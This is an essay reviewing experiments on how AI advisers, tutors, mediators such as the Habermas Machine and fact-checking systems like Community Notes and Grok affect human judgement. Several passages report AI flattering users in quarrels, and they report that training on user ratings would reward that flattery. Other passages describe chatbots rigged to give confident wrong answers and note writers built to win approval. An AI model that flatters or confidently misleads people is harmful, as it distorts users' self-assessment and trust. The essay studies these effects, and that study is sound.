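Forecasting assistants seem to help even when their advice is mediocre. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), 991 people answered six forecasting questions. Some could consult an assistant designed to reason like a superforecaster, and others one designed to be overconfident and neglect base rates. Both groups were 24–28% more accurate than a control group, whose assistant used a less advanced model and gave no numerical predictions. Without one unusual question that distorted these results, the superforecasting assistant improved accuracy by 41% and the overconfident one by 29%.

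The bad assistant may still have supplied useful facts, or an overconfident number may be a better starting point than none. Everyone had help from AI, so the experiment doesn't show how much either assistant would help compared with working alone.

Advice that is simply wrong does more damage. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 1,372 people puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. In one classic puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Some participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly programmed to give either the right answer or a confident wrong one. According to Wharton Executive Education (2026), people who consulted it scored 25 percentage points above the baseline when it was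 right and 15 points below when it was wrong.

On these figures, consulting the chatbot improves accuracy on average if the chatbot is right more than 37.5% of the time, since 0.375 × 25 equals 0.625 × 15. A chatbot that is right 95% of the time would raise accuracy by 23 points. But its errors might be concentrated in unfamiliar situations, where a mistake could matter far more than hundreds of small improvements.

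Bad advice also makes people less willing to admit ignorance. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people were asked about small visual details in films and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that their AI model nearly always got wrong. In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36% of the time, compared with 6% for people who could consult it.

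In a later experiment with 812 people, access to AI cut the share of correct answers from 28% to 10% and raised average confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100. Paying 10 cents for each right answer and deducting 10 cents for each wrong one raised the AI group's share to 17%, but people without AI got 33% right under the same terms. In the last experiment, the AI's advice appeared unrequested, and people still almost stopped saying "I don't know". This is a warning for designers of "guardian angel" tools that volunteer advice. A fluent AI adviser relying on the same poor sources as American intelligence agencies could have made them even more overconfident about Iraq's weapons.

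People can learn to distrust a bad adviser, but they need to find out when it was wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, gave participants 30 hard questions about science, logic and probability, then had them discuss five with an adviser. In the first two of their four experiments, the adviser was an AI that argued for the right answer to all, half or none of the first four questions discussed. The fifth question tested how much participants now trusted it.

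When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, they followed a previously helpful AI 67% of the time and a previously unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, which was not a reliable difference. People who use AI for forecasts will eventually get such feedback, but those who use it for moral advice may never get any.

Discussion also gave correct answers little advantage. The advisers were more persuasive when arguing for the right answer than for a wrong one only if participants had initially been very confident. If Costello and colleagues had told their AI to defend false beliefs, facts alone might not have protected participants from being persuaded.

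People should judge better when they can check an AI's answer, but those who can't may feel just as sure of it. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), participants answered questions about videos, and the researchers secretly replaced a reliable AI assistant with a deceptive one. Accuracy fell to about 20% among people who hadn't watched the relevant part, yet their confidence hardly changed.

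Some of that confidence may come from the AI. The review *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment in which people became more confident in their own judgement when an AI sounded more confident, and remained so after the AI was gone. Training AI to express the right amount of confidence could therefore improve its users' calibration as well as its own.

### Moral advice and the direction it pushes

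When asked whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, early ChatGPT sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023) reports an experiment in which 767 Americans each read one of these answers before judging a version of the trolley dilemma. Participants tended to side with the answer they had read, even when they knew a chatbot had written it, and they underestimated its influence on them.

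The inconsistency makes the experiment informative even though nobody can prove which answer is right. Suppose that without advice, half of people would approve of the sacrifice, and that one answer raises this to 60% while the other lowers it to 40%. Whichever view is correct, one answer misleads as many people as the other corrects. Krügel and colleagues think consistent advice could improve moral judgement, but it could also push everyone in the same wrong direction.

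*Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) reports two studies with 1,925 people, in which ChatGPT's advice influenced decisions about as much as an expert's. But it didn't sway some decisions based on negative emotions, and it couldn't persuade people to take a smaller reward immediately. People who were especially afraid of being wrong followed both kinds of advice more, whether or not they trusted AI.

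These experiments show that AI can change people's moral judgements, but neither was designed to show that it improves them. Testing for improvement would require a standard that doesn't assume which moral answer is right. Researchers could test whether people who use a tool like CONSIDER get better at stating an opposing view in terms its supporters accept, get more of the relevant facts right, and still endorse their conclusions a month later, after hearing the best case against them. Until someone runs such trials, the claim that AI can help people reflect, and so lead to a better future, rests mostly on theory.

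### Flattery and the other side of a quarrel

Everyday moral advice is more often about quarrels than trolley problems. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on the effects of flattering AI advice, with 1,604 participants in total. In one, 804 people imagined being the person most readers had judged to be in the wrong in a quarrel, then read either a flattering or a more candid AI response. In the other, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a flattering or a candid AI for eight rounds.

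After using the flattering AI to discuss a quarrel of their own, people rated themselves 1.0 point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and 0.5 points less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were larger for imagined quarrels, at 2.0 and 1.5 points. One possible reason for these effects is that the flattering AI mentioned the other person and their point of view less often.

People also rated the flattering answers about 9% higher in quality, put more trust in the AI that gave them, and were more willing to use it again. A company that trained its AI on users' ratings would therefore reward the behaviour that makes users worse at seeing their own faults.

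Both groups used AI, so the experiments don't show how much of the gap arose because the flattering version did harm and how much because the candid one helped. If the candid version did help, a well-designed adviser could make people more willing to settle their quarrels than they would be alone. Cheng and colleagues also measured what people said they would do, not whether they later apologised. In the real quarrels, some people may have been right and owed nobody an apology.

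Flattery can also help an AI change someone's mind. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, it was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion. An AI adviser that never simply agrees with its users could still persuade them by praising their reasoning.

### Reasoning after the help is gone

People who rely on AI may lose the ability to notice its mistakes. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Grace Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people. Some participants practised with GPT-5, which would give them the answer if they asked, while others practised alone. After about ten minutes, the researchers removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems.

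| Task | People in the analysis | Solved after practising with AI | Solved after practising alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% |
| Fractions, with a test of ability beforehand | 585 | 71% | 77% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% |

The first result probably exaggerates the harm. The researchers excluded people who solved too few practice problems, but weaker participants could avoid exclusion by asking the AI. The second experiment fixed this flaw, and the gap shrank to 6 percentage points. People who had used AI also skipped more of the final problems, though in the second experiment this difference could easily have been due to chance.

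In the second experiment, people who had mainly asked the AI for answers later solved 65% of the problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, almost the same as people who had practised alone. Participants chose how to use the AI, so some may have asked for answers partly because they were less motivated. Their lower scores may also reflect missed practice more than lost skill, since the people working alone had just attempted eleven problems by themselves. Nobody tested whether the gap lasted until the next day.

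*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* (Jing Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026) reports on a semester-long trial with 2,379 undergraduates at the University of Maryland. The researchers randomly chose 15 of 30 instructors to add an AI tutor to their courses (Barshay, 2026, *Same researcher, opposite results*). Access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations compared with sections of the same course without it, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 36th percentile. Students with access also participated much less in online course activities. About 74% of requests to the tutor were for information, explanations or solutions, and under 1% were for feedback on the student's own work.

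Using the tutor probably did not cause the lower grades. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15% of the students with access ever used it. If the whole effect came through them, the tutor would have had to lower each student's grade by roughly 2.5 standard deviations, enough to move an average student into the bottom 1% of the class. With only 30 instructors, differences in teaching or grading could explain some of the result. Perhaps the official tutor also encouraged students to use other chatbots more.

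Students did better in a larger trial that let instructors design the tools. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) studied 7,200 students over three semesters. Instructors built exam practice, role-playing exercises and coaches that asked Socratic questions, and most required students to attempt a problem before seeing an answer. Scores on exams taken without AI rose by 0.32 SD (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.59). Some of the gain may have come from instructors thinking harder about their courses, which an off-the-shelf tutor wouldn't lead them to do.

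Two other trials make it less clear that AI should ask questions instead of giving answers. *One Click Away* (2026) describes a two-year experiment in 18 Tennessee middle schools with an AI tutor set to coach students. Maths scores rose by only 0.06–0.08 SD over a school year, much like the gains from the same practice website without AI. In *AI tutoring enhances student learning without crowding out reading effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke), 334 university students prepared for an exam and were paid for good results. Access to an AI tutor raised scores by 0.23 SD, and students who could use it freely scored higher than those who had to read by themselves first.

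The students' aims may explain the results better than the tutor's style does. The students in Fischer and colleagues' study benefited from learning the material, so they had a reason to study the AI's answers. Grace Liu and colleagues paid participants the same however many problems they solved, so participants lost nothing by copying answers. An official who wants to understand a crisis might learn from an AI adviser. One who only needs a briefing paragraph by noon might learn nothing and become less able to spot a bad paragraph next time.

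### From volunteers to leaders in a crisis

None of these experiments tested a head of government in a real crisis. Leaders have expert staff who can check an AI's claims, and some leaders may be better than most volunteers at resisting bad advice. Jones and colleagues found that people who enjoy hard thinking were harder to mislead, and Shaw and Nave found the same for people who were good at solving unfamiliar problems.

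Pressure alone probably won't make leaders careful. In one of Shaw and Nave's experiments, 485 people could consult the chatbot, and half had only 30 seconds per puzzle. According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, the time limit generally reduced accuracy, but people still relied heavily on the AI. In another experiment, a 20-cent bonus with instant feedback improved results, though faulty advice still made them worse. A president has far more at stake, but will rarely learn whether the advice was right before the next decision.

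Jones and colleagues' participants trusted the AI readily at first and became warier only after seeing it fail. A leader who first consults an AI during a crisis would likewise not yet have seen it fail. Leaders and their staff could get that experience in advance by practising on questions with known answers, with some deliberately wrong advice mixed in. This would resemble Finnveden's proposed test of whether people notice a misleading forecaster.

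The averages also mean something different when only one person's belief matters. A tool that moves 23% of believers across the midpoint could change public opinion a great deal. Judging by the same figure, it would probably fail to persuade a single leader who held the false belief, even if that leader agreed to the conversation, which Stalin would not have done.

The experiments on flattery may also be relevant to international crises. To devise an option like Kennedy's blockade, a leader has to think about what the other side can accept. An AI that keeps telling the leader that their country is in the right might make such options harder to see. A quarrel between friends is a poor model of a nuclear standoff, but researchers could test the idea in war games. They could give experienced officials either a flattering or a candid AI adviser and count how often the officials offer the other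 side a way out.

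## Experiments on groups: AI as a mediator of deliberation

An AI adviser that talks with one person hears only that person's side of a dispute, whereas an AI mediator hears from everyone. Researchers have mostly judged AI mediators by how much people agree afterwards, though a few trials have also checked whether the group got the right answer.

### How the Habermas Machine works

The best-known AI mediator is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that people reasoning together under ideal conditions would agree. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker et al., 2024) tested it on groups of about five people who never spoke to each other directly.

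Suppose the question is whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each participant has five minutes to write a short opinion in private. One language model uses the opinions to draft 16 statements on the group's behalf. A second, smaller model predicts how each participant would rank the drafts, and a voting rule called the Schulze method combines the predicted rankings. Here is a small invented example with three people and three drafts:

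| Draft statement | Priya | Tom | Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Lower the voting age to 16 for all elections | 1st | 3rd | 2nd |
| B. Keep the voting age at 18 | 3rd | 1st | 3rd |
| C. Lower it to 16 for local elections only | 2nd | 2nd | 1st |

Each draft is one person's favourite, so counting first choices would produce a tie. The Schulze method compares the drafts in pairs. Tom and Ruth prefer C to A, and Priya and Ruth prefer C to B, so C wins both its contests and becomes the group's statement. (If every draft loses to some other draft, the method compares chains of victories and judges each chain by its narrowest win.)

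The result depends on accurate predictions. If the second model wrongly predicted that Ruth prefers A to C, A would win instead. The system therefore runs the simulated election several times, and the participants rank the winning statements themselves. They criticise the top one in private. Tom might object that C doesn't mention what happens after the first local elections. The system drafts new statements that take the criticisms into account, and the participants vote again. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

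### How far it brought people together

The experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK. To compare the AI with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to be the mediator, who was offered a bonus for writing statements the group preferred. Participants preferred the AI's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time.

The human mediators had some training but were not professionals, and this experiment left out the round of criticism. The AI's statements were also about 20% longer, though people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside judges found the AI's statements clearer and more informative. Their ratings did not differ reliably on whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

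Tessler and colleagues measured agreement by subtracting the minority's share of the group from the majority's. A group of five that splits three to two scores 20 points, and one that splits four to one scores 60. Agreement rose by about 8 points on average, as if one person had joined the majority in every fifth discussion. In one set of groups, the share of unanimous groups rose from 23% to 39%.

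Agreement did not rise among 372 people who only read and rated each other's opinions, so the increase in mediated groups seems to have come from the mediation itself. It may not have required AI, however, since groups converged about as much when they preferred the human mediator's statement.

The study also included a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. Every group discussed the same nine questions over three weekly one-hour sessions. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit didn't change.

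Whether these changes were improvements is a matter of opinion. The researchers found no sign that biased statements had caused them, but the assembly had none of the expert testimony that real citizens' assemblies usually include. Participants may have become wiser about prisons, or they may only have heard the same popular arguments in every group.

In a deliberative poll, as *DeliberationBench* (2026) explains, a random sample of citizens receives balanced briefings, discusses them in small groups and questions competing experts. Participants aren't asked to agree. Researchers have measured gains in knowledge as well as changes of opinion.

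Software can now run the small-group discussions in these polls. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) describes a Stanford platform that manages the queue of speakers, prompts quiet people and suggests neglected arguments. More than 30,000 people have used it. In a randomised trial in Finland, opinions shifted by similar amounts whether people met in person with a human moderator, by video with a human moderator, or on the platform without one. A trial in Nepal had mostly similar results. Automated moderation therefore seems to preserve the effects of deliberation on opinion at a much lower cost, which matters if the aim is to involve millions of people.

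### When groups agree on a wrong answer

Psychologists can test a group's judgement with a "hidden profile", a puzzle in which each member has only some of the facts and the group must combine them to find the best option. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked 281 groups of five to choose between three fictional cities for a sporting event. Every member's own facts favoured the same wrong city.

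An AI facilitator based on GPT-4o led groups to share about three more of the 30 facts than unaided groups did. All five members contributed something new in 61% of the groups with AI, compared with 39% of unaided groups. But 23% of the groups with AI chose the best city, compared with 31% of unaided groups, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Across the whole experiment, all five members reported the same decision in 254 groups, but only about 74 groups chose the best city. At least 180 groups, or 64% of all groups, must therefore have unanimously chosen a wrong one. Missing facts were only part of the problem. In 63% of the AI's groups, counting the good and bad points that members had mentioned would have identified the best city. The groups had seen the evidence but still preferred the city they had liked at the start.

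*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer facilitator, which did better. The study asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three job candidates. The facilitator, GPT-5, summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued for an alternative when a group seemed to be agreeing too soon. It wasn't given the right answer. Groups chose the best candidate 57% of the time with its help and 33% without it, an odds ratio of 2.7 (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 5.6).

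The puzzle was easier in one respect. Each member's facts pointed to a different candidate, so the group had no shared mistake to overcome. A group succeeded only if all three members voted for the right person, and groups with AI were much more likely to be unanimous. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from persuading a last dissenter when the other two members had already found the answer.

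Many of the officials who misjudged Iraq's weapons began with the same false belief, so their situation was more like the first experiment than the second. A facilitator for such a group would need to make members both share and weigh the evidence against their favourite option. Córdova and colleagues tested their three techniques only in combination, so it isn't clear how much the devil's advocate contributed.

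### Opinion maps and summaries for thousands of people

Polis, an open-source website that governments have used since the 2010s, can involve far more people than a discussion. Participants see one short statement at a time and choose agree, disagree or pass. They can't reply to each other, but they can submit their own statements. The software groups people who vote alike and shows which statements the groups agree or disagree on.

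The resulting map depends partly on the organisers and the software's design. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) analysed 119 Polis conversations and found that organisers typically wrote 23 opening statements. About half blocked new statements until they had approved them. For years, the software also showed popular statements more often. After ten votes, a statement that everyone supported was 121 times as likely to appear next as one that everyone opposed, other things being equal. This may be one reason 82% of statements drew more agreement than disagreement.

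Polis reports at most five groups, and the number it reports depends on the order in which votes arrive. When Gelauff recalculated the groups from the final votes, the number changed in 42 of 112 conversations. If a headline describes a public divided into two camps, that division could therefore be due in good part to the software.

In early 2025, officials in Warren County, Kentucky, used Polis to ask residents what they wanted for the county over the next 25 years. Nearly 8,000 people contributed 3,940 ideas and over a million votes, according to *Reimagining the Town Hall Meeting for the AI Age* by Jigsaw, the Google unit that helped run the exercise. Apolitical reports that an AI tool sorted the ideas in minutes, which would have taken people days or weeks. Volunteers then met in eight groups to develop recommendations, according to Warren County's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026). Anyone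 could join the online conversation, so the results show what the most interested residents wanted. A national follow-up recruited about 2,500 Americans to form a representative sample, PBS reported.

British officials use an AI tool called Consult to sort replies to public consultations by theme. Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) describes a test in which 125 people checked the tool's work on 87,738 responses about disability benefits and employment support. The reviewers' sorting matched the tool's more closely than it matched other reviewers'. This is good evidence that Consult can file responses under the right themes, but the test didn't measure whether ministers made better decisions as a result.

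Summaries of large consultations can also lose unusual views. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) reports that when language models summarised 1,000 opinions at a time, every model tested represented people with minority opinions less well than everyone else. This matters because the response a minister most needs to see may come from the one person in a thousand who has noticed a fatal flaw in a policy.

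### People and minds without a voice

A mediator can only represent those who take part. Suppose five owners of digital minds discuss whether they may delete those minds. The owners could agree unanimously after a fair process. The round of criticism wouldn't include the minds' objections, because the minds wouldn't be there to write any. Animals and future generations would be absent in the same way.

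Habermas's own approach to ethics implies that this is wrong. *Discursive Ethics as a Normative Foundation* explains that the approach entitles the people a decision affects to present their interests. The follow-up paper by Tessler, Evans and colleagues, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026), suggests that larger deliberations could narrow the gap between those who take part and those who bear the consequences. That would help citizens who now go unheard, but it can't bring in people who haven't been born.

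AI systems could speak for absent parties, but so far they have been poor substitutes even for living people. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) tested AI agents built from the survey records of 498 people in a 2017 deliberative poll about two nuclear reactors. The agents failed to reproduce the panel's initial opinions or the way those opinions changed. *DOCKET* (2026) reports that AI-written comments on proposed American regulations didn't reflect the range of concerns that real groups raised. About 60% of the AI's points were about procedure, compared with 16% of people's, and the AI hardly ever mentioned personal experience.

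Researchers found these errors by comparing the AI with real people, which they can't do for the people of 2200. An AI advocate could still be useful even if it didn't represent them accurately. For instance, it could raise an objection to deletion that the owners had to answer. Giving it a vote would be much harder to justify.

AI representatives could also replace people who are merely busy, as on *Habermolt* (2026), a platform where AI agents deliberate for their users. But an agent can change its position without its user reflecting on the question. *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) objects that this kind of delegation could leave out some of what makes democratic decisions better, including the way people change their own preferences through politics.

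### Wording that hides the dispute

All five owners could endorse the statement "We should treat digital minds with appropriate respect", even though one might think respect rules out deletion and another might think it requires only a polite warning beforehand. If only three of the five would support a ban on deletion, a system that seeks the widest endorsement will choose the vaguer statement.

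In their follow-up, Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that using the Habermas Machine with very large groups might produce "short, bland statements that say little of substance". They propose working in stages. A thousand people would first find common ground at a hundred tables of ten, and the system would then look for agreement among the tables. People could inspect the statements at each stage, but the statements could get vaguer if each round removed whatever the next group might reject.

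Researchers could test for hidden disagreement. After a group endorsed a statement, each member would privately apply it to several specific cases, such as an owner who deletes a digital mind to save money. If their answers differed as much as they did before the deliberation, the members would have agreed only on the wording. The test would also be useful for AI tools that negotiate treaties.

A mediator can be useful even if the group still disagrees. It could report that the group wants to prevent suffering but disagrees about whether deletion causes any. Officials would then know what to investigate next. Some critics think it is a mistake to pursue consensus at all. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that Habermas never wanted people to steer discussions towards agreement.

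### The case for a fair procedure

Defenders of AI mediation reply that people can have good reason to accept a result they think is wrong. Someone who loses a fair vote usually accepts the winner, and participants may endorse a group statement because everyone had an equal say in it. On this view, the Habermas Machine's treatment of minorities matters more than the 8-point rise in agreement. Minorities made up 29% of the divided groups on average. Their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements, which rose to 36% after the round of criticism.

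Criticism can also help a group find its mistakes. If each of five people has an independent 30% chance of noticing a flaw in a statement, there is an 83% chance that at least one of them will. Participants preferred the revised statements about two-thirds of the time. In a separate experiment, participants ranked revisions that used their criticisms above revisions that ignored them, so people didn't prefer the revised statements only because they had put in more effort.

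That still measures approval, and the hidden-profile experiments show that a group can hear the decisive facts and reject them. Tessler and colleagues note that their system doesn't check facts, so ill-informed opinions can produce an ill-informed statement. A fair procedure can't determine whether digital minds suffer, even though it can give people a reason to obey a decision about them.

Some of Habermas's followers would go further on moral questions. *In Defence of Moral Pluralism and Compromise in Health Care Networks* describes Habermas's view that proper deliberation makes a moral answer right, rather than revealing which answer is right. If so, the distinction between agreement and correctness partly disappears, but only when everyone is honest and willing to change their mind. An hour of online discussion among paid volunteers falls far short of that ideal, as does any discussion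 that leaves out the people with the most to lose.

### Stakes, strategy and the choice of question

The Habermas Machine's participants had little reason to lie about their preferences, because their decisions changed nothing in Britain. In the voting-age example, Priya could pretend to prefer B to C. Each draft would then beat one rival and lose to the other by two votes to one. If the system broke the tie at random, Priya's favourite would have a one-in-three chance instead of none. B, her last choice, would have the same chance, so the lie would appeal only to someone who thought the compromise, C, was little better than defeat, as people in bitter political conflicts often do.

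In the follow-up, Tessler and colleagues say that participants might learn to manipulate the system through repeated use, and that nobody knows whether people would act in good faith when the political stakes were real. They intend the system's statements as proposals that people can reject, not binding decisions. Making the statements binding would give participants more reason to take the discussion seriously, but also to manipulate the system.

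Some people might refuse to take part if AI is involved. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025) describes a survey experiment that told people, at random, that either a human or an AI would run parts of a discussion. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports that people were less willing to join when AI was involved, especially if they already distrusted it. An AI-run assembly on how to govern AI could therefore include too few critics of AI.

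Whoever sets the question also has a lot of power over the answer. In the British experiments, a language model generated the questions and the researchers chose which ones to use. During the Cuban missile crisis, an AI mediator could have found common ground between supporters of an air strike and those of a blockade without anyone proposing diplomacy.

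## Deployed systems: fact-checking and advice in daily use

In the Habermas Machine's trials, researchers chose the questions and the answers had no practical effect. On Community Notes, the fact-checking system of the social network X, volunteers choose which posts to correct, and a successful correction, or note, appears publicly under the post. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies that found many volunteers are partisan, judging political opponents' posts more harshly and tending to rate opponents' notes as unhelpful.

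### How X chooses which notes to display

A volunteer writes a short note explaining what is misleading about a post, and other volunteers rate the note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). If X simply counted these votes, the larger political camp could publish whatever it liked. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe a method that makes this harder. Their software models each rating as a sum:

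predicted rating = baseline + rater term + note term + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The baseline reflects how generously people rate in general, and the rater term reflects how generous one person is. The product at the end accounts for partisan approval, and is positive when the rater and the note lean the same way and negative when they lean opposite ways. The note term is the approval that generosity and politics don't explain. X displays a note if its note term is at least 0.40 and it meets some other conditions. The software estimates the viewpoints from the ratings alone, by finding the values that best reproduce them.

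In an invented example with two notes, the baseline is 0.2, every rater term is zero, and the viewpoint is −1 for raters on the left and +1 for raters on the right.

| | Helpful ratings from the left | Helpful ratings from the right | Helpful overall | Note's viewpoint | Note term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan note | 16 of 16 | 0 of 4 | 80% | −0.5 | 0.3 |
| Bridging note | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 70% | 0 | 0.5 |

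For the partisan note, the terms add up to 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1 on the left and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0 on the right, matching each side's ratings. The partisan note has more support than the bridging note but does not reach the threshold.

The real system is more cautious. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) reports that the system pulls every note's term towards zero, as if the note had started with about nine extra ratings that found no merit in it. With 20 ratings, the bridging note's term would shrink from 0.5 to just under 0.35, so X wouldn't display the note until it had 36 ratings of the same quality. A note that everyone on both sides found helpful would need only nine.

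### Good notes that arrive late

Volunteers' notes are mostly accurate, at least on subjects with good sources. ASCP's *Community Notes On X Debunk COVID-19 Vaccine Misinformation, Study Finds* (2024) reports that 97% of 205 randomly chosen notes about COVID vaccines were entirely accurate. Notes also affect what readers believe. In a survey experiment by Wojcik and colleagues, people who saw a note that the software had scored highly were about 26% less likely to agree with the misleading post, and the effect did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans.

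Notes do much less to stop a post from spreading, because they usually come too late. One study found that reposts fall by 46% once a note appears. But estimates of the average delay range from 15 to 26 hours, and Mohammadi and colleagues cite a finding that a post has typically reached 80% of its audience after 15 hours. Cutting the remaining 20% by 46% would reduce the total spread by about 9%. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) reports that one research team first found that notes cut the spread of misleading posts by 61% and later found no effect on engagement with misinformation, a discrepancy that the delay may explain.

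X displays about 9% of notes, and it is least likely to display accurate notes on the most polarising subjects. Mohammadi and colleagues cite a report that X never showed users 74% of the accurate notes about the 2024 American presidential election. The rule that blocks partisan notes also blocks true notes that one side dislikes. If the system had existed in early 2003, a note saying that inspectors had found no weapons stockpiles in Iraq might have stayed hidden because supporters of the war rated it unhelpful.

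Other notes fail because too few people rate them. Laprevotte looked at about 530,000 notes that met every main condition except the threshold of 0.40. A third of them had ratings that were good enough but too few in number. Among the older notes in this third, 44% received no more ratings from established volunteers after the note's first day.

Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once the evidence for it is at least as strong as the evidence for several notes that X has already published, on eight measures. These include support and opposition on each side of the political divide. On past data, this rule would have added about 36,000 notes. A broad sample of raters judged them about as helpful as the notes that only X's method selected. Notes that both methods published would have appeared only slightly sooner, by a median of 0.9 hours.

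The shortage of raters is also a problem for Forethought's proposal to extend such notes to the whole internet. A viral post can attract 36 raters in an hour, but a misleading page on a small website might never attract that many unless AI also did some of the rating.

### AI systems that write notes

So far, X has let AI write notes but not rate them. Since September 2025, outside developers have been able to run AI writers that submit notes to the same volunteers. The Community Notes team also runs its own, the Community Writer. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Community Writer wrote 52% of the notes X displayed in June 2026. The daily number of displayed notes rose by 86% in the year after X began allowing AI writers.

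The Community Writer finds posts that need attention partly through users who request a note or ask Grok, the chatbot built into X, whether a post is true. One model predicts whether any note on the post would be displayed. Two versions of Grok then research the post and draft notes, and other models reject the drafts that volunteers would probably dislike. After submitting a note, the system checks the note's ratings every minute and deletes it if it seems bound to fail, sometimes after only three ratings.

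Comparisons of how often X displays AI and human notes seem to conflict. The American think tank R Street found in *AI Writers on Community Notes* that X displayed 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human ones between September 2025 and March 2026. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer for three months and found that X displayed 13% of its notes and 18% of human notes on the same posts.

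Each comparison favours either the AI or the human writers. R Street counted every human note, including many on cryptocurrency spam, which AI writers mostly leave alone. In Li and Bakker's study, AI writers could see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so most human notes came first and collected more ratings. When they counted only ratings from volunteers who had rated every note on a post, the AI's notes scored slightly higher than the human ones, at 0.21 against 0.18. Raters on the left and in the centre clearly preferred the AI's notes, while those on the right preferred them only slightly. AI is therefore probably at least as good as the average volunteer at writing notes that both left and right accept.

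It is harder to say whether AI writers are more truthful, because the Community Writer is built to win approval at every stage. Raters who usually disagree are much harder to flatter than a single user, but they may share a false belief or miss an error that only a specialist would notice. Seeking approval also creates an incentive to avoid divisive posts, though AI writers do still write about politics. R Street found that X displayed 15.8% of their political notes, compared with 5.7% of political notes written by people.

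AI has also concentrated note writing among fewer accounts. The news site Indicator found that eight AI accounts wrote half of the notes displayed in the first three weeks of May 2026. A bias in one of these systems could affect thousands of corrections, and trust lock-in could make that system hard to replace.

*Beyond the Crowd* (2025) reports that health posts went a median of 10.4 hours before somebody wrote a note, and that the note then took another 7.2 hours to get a verdict. AI can shorten the first delay by writing notes faster, but the second depends on volunteers.

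### Asking a chatbot whether a post is true

Grok usually answers within seconds, and nobody has to approve its answer. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand counted 1.67 million English-language fact-checking requests on X to Grok or Perplexity, a rival AI service, between February and September 2025. On a sample of 100 posts, Grok agreed with human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time. In a later version of the study, which used 188 posts, the figures were 57.9% and 59.3%. So on contested posts, a second professional opinion may not be much more reliable than Grok's.

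People who asked Grok were more often Republicans, and people who asked Perplexity were more often Democrats, so comparing the two chatbots roughly tests Finnveden's hope that systems trusted by opposing groups would reach the same answers. They agreed on 52.6% of the posts both had rated. On 13.6%, one rated the claim true and the other false. In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, AI fact-checks improved the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. But when people knew that a fact-check came from Grok, their response depended on their party.

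Chatbots can also confirm that a claim is true, which Community Notes cannot. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) examines 29,294 posts that people asked Grok about in early 2026. Grok rated 51.4% of the posts true when it gave a clear verdict. Only 3.3% of the posts carried a displayed note, partly because X never displays notes that confirm a post, though volunteers had written 2,981 such notes on these posts.

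Some of these Grok verdicts may be wrong, although Perplexity's model agreed with more than three-quarters of them in a sample. If they are roughly right, people who use X need help as much with true claims they doubt as with false claims they might believe. A claim checker that only flags falsehoods could make people doubt more true claims, since some experiments have found that warnings about misinformation also lower trust in accurate news.

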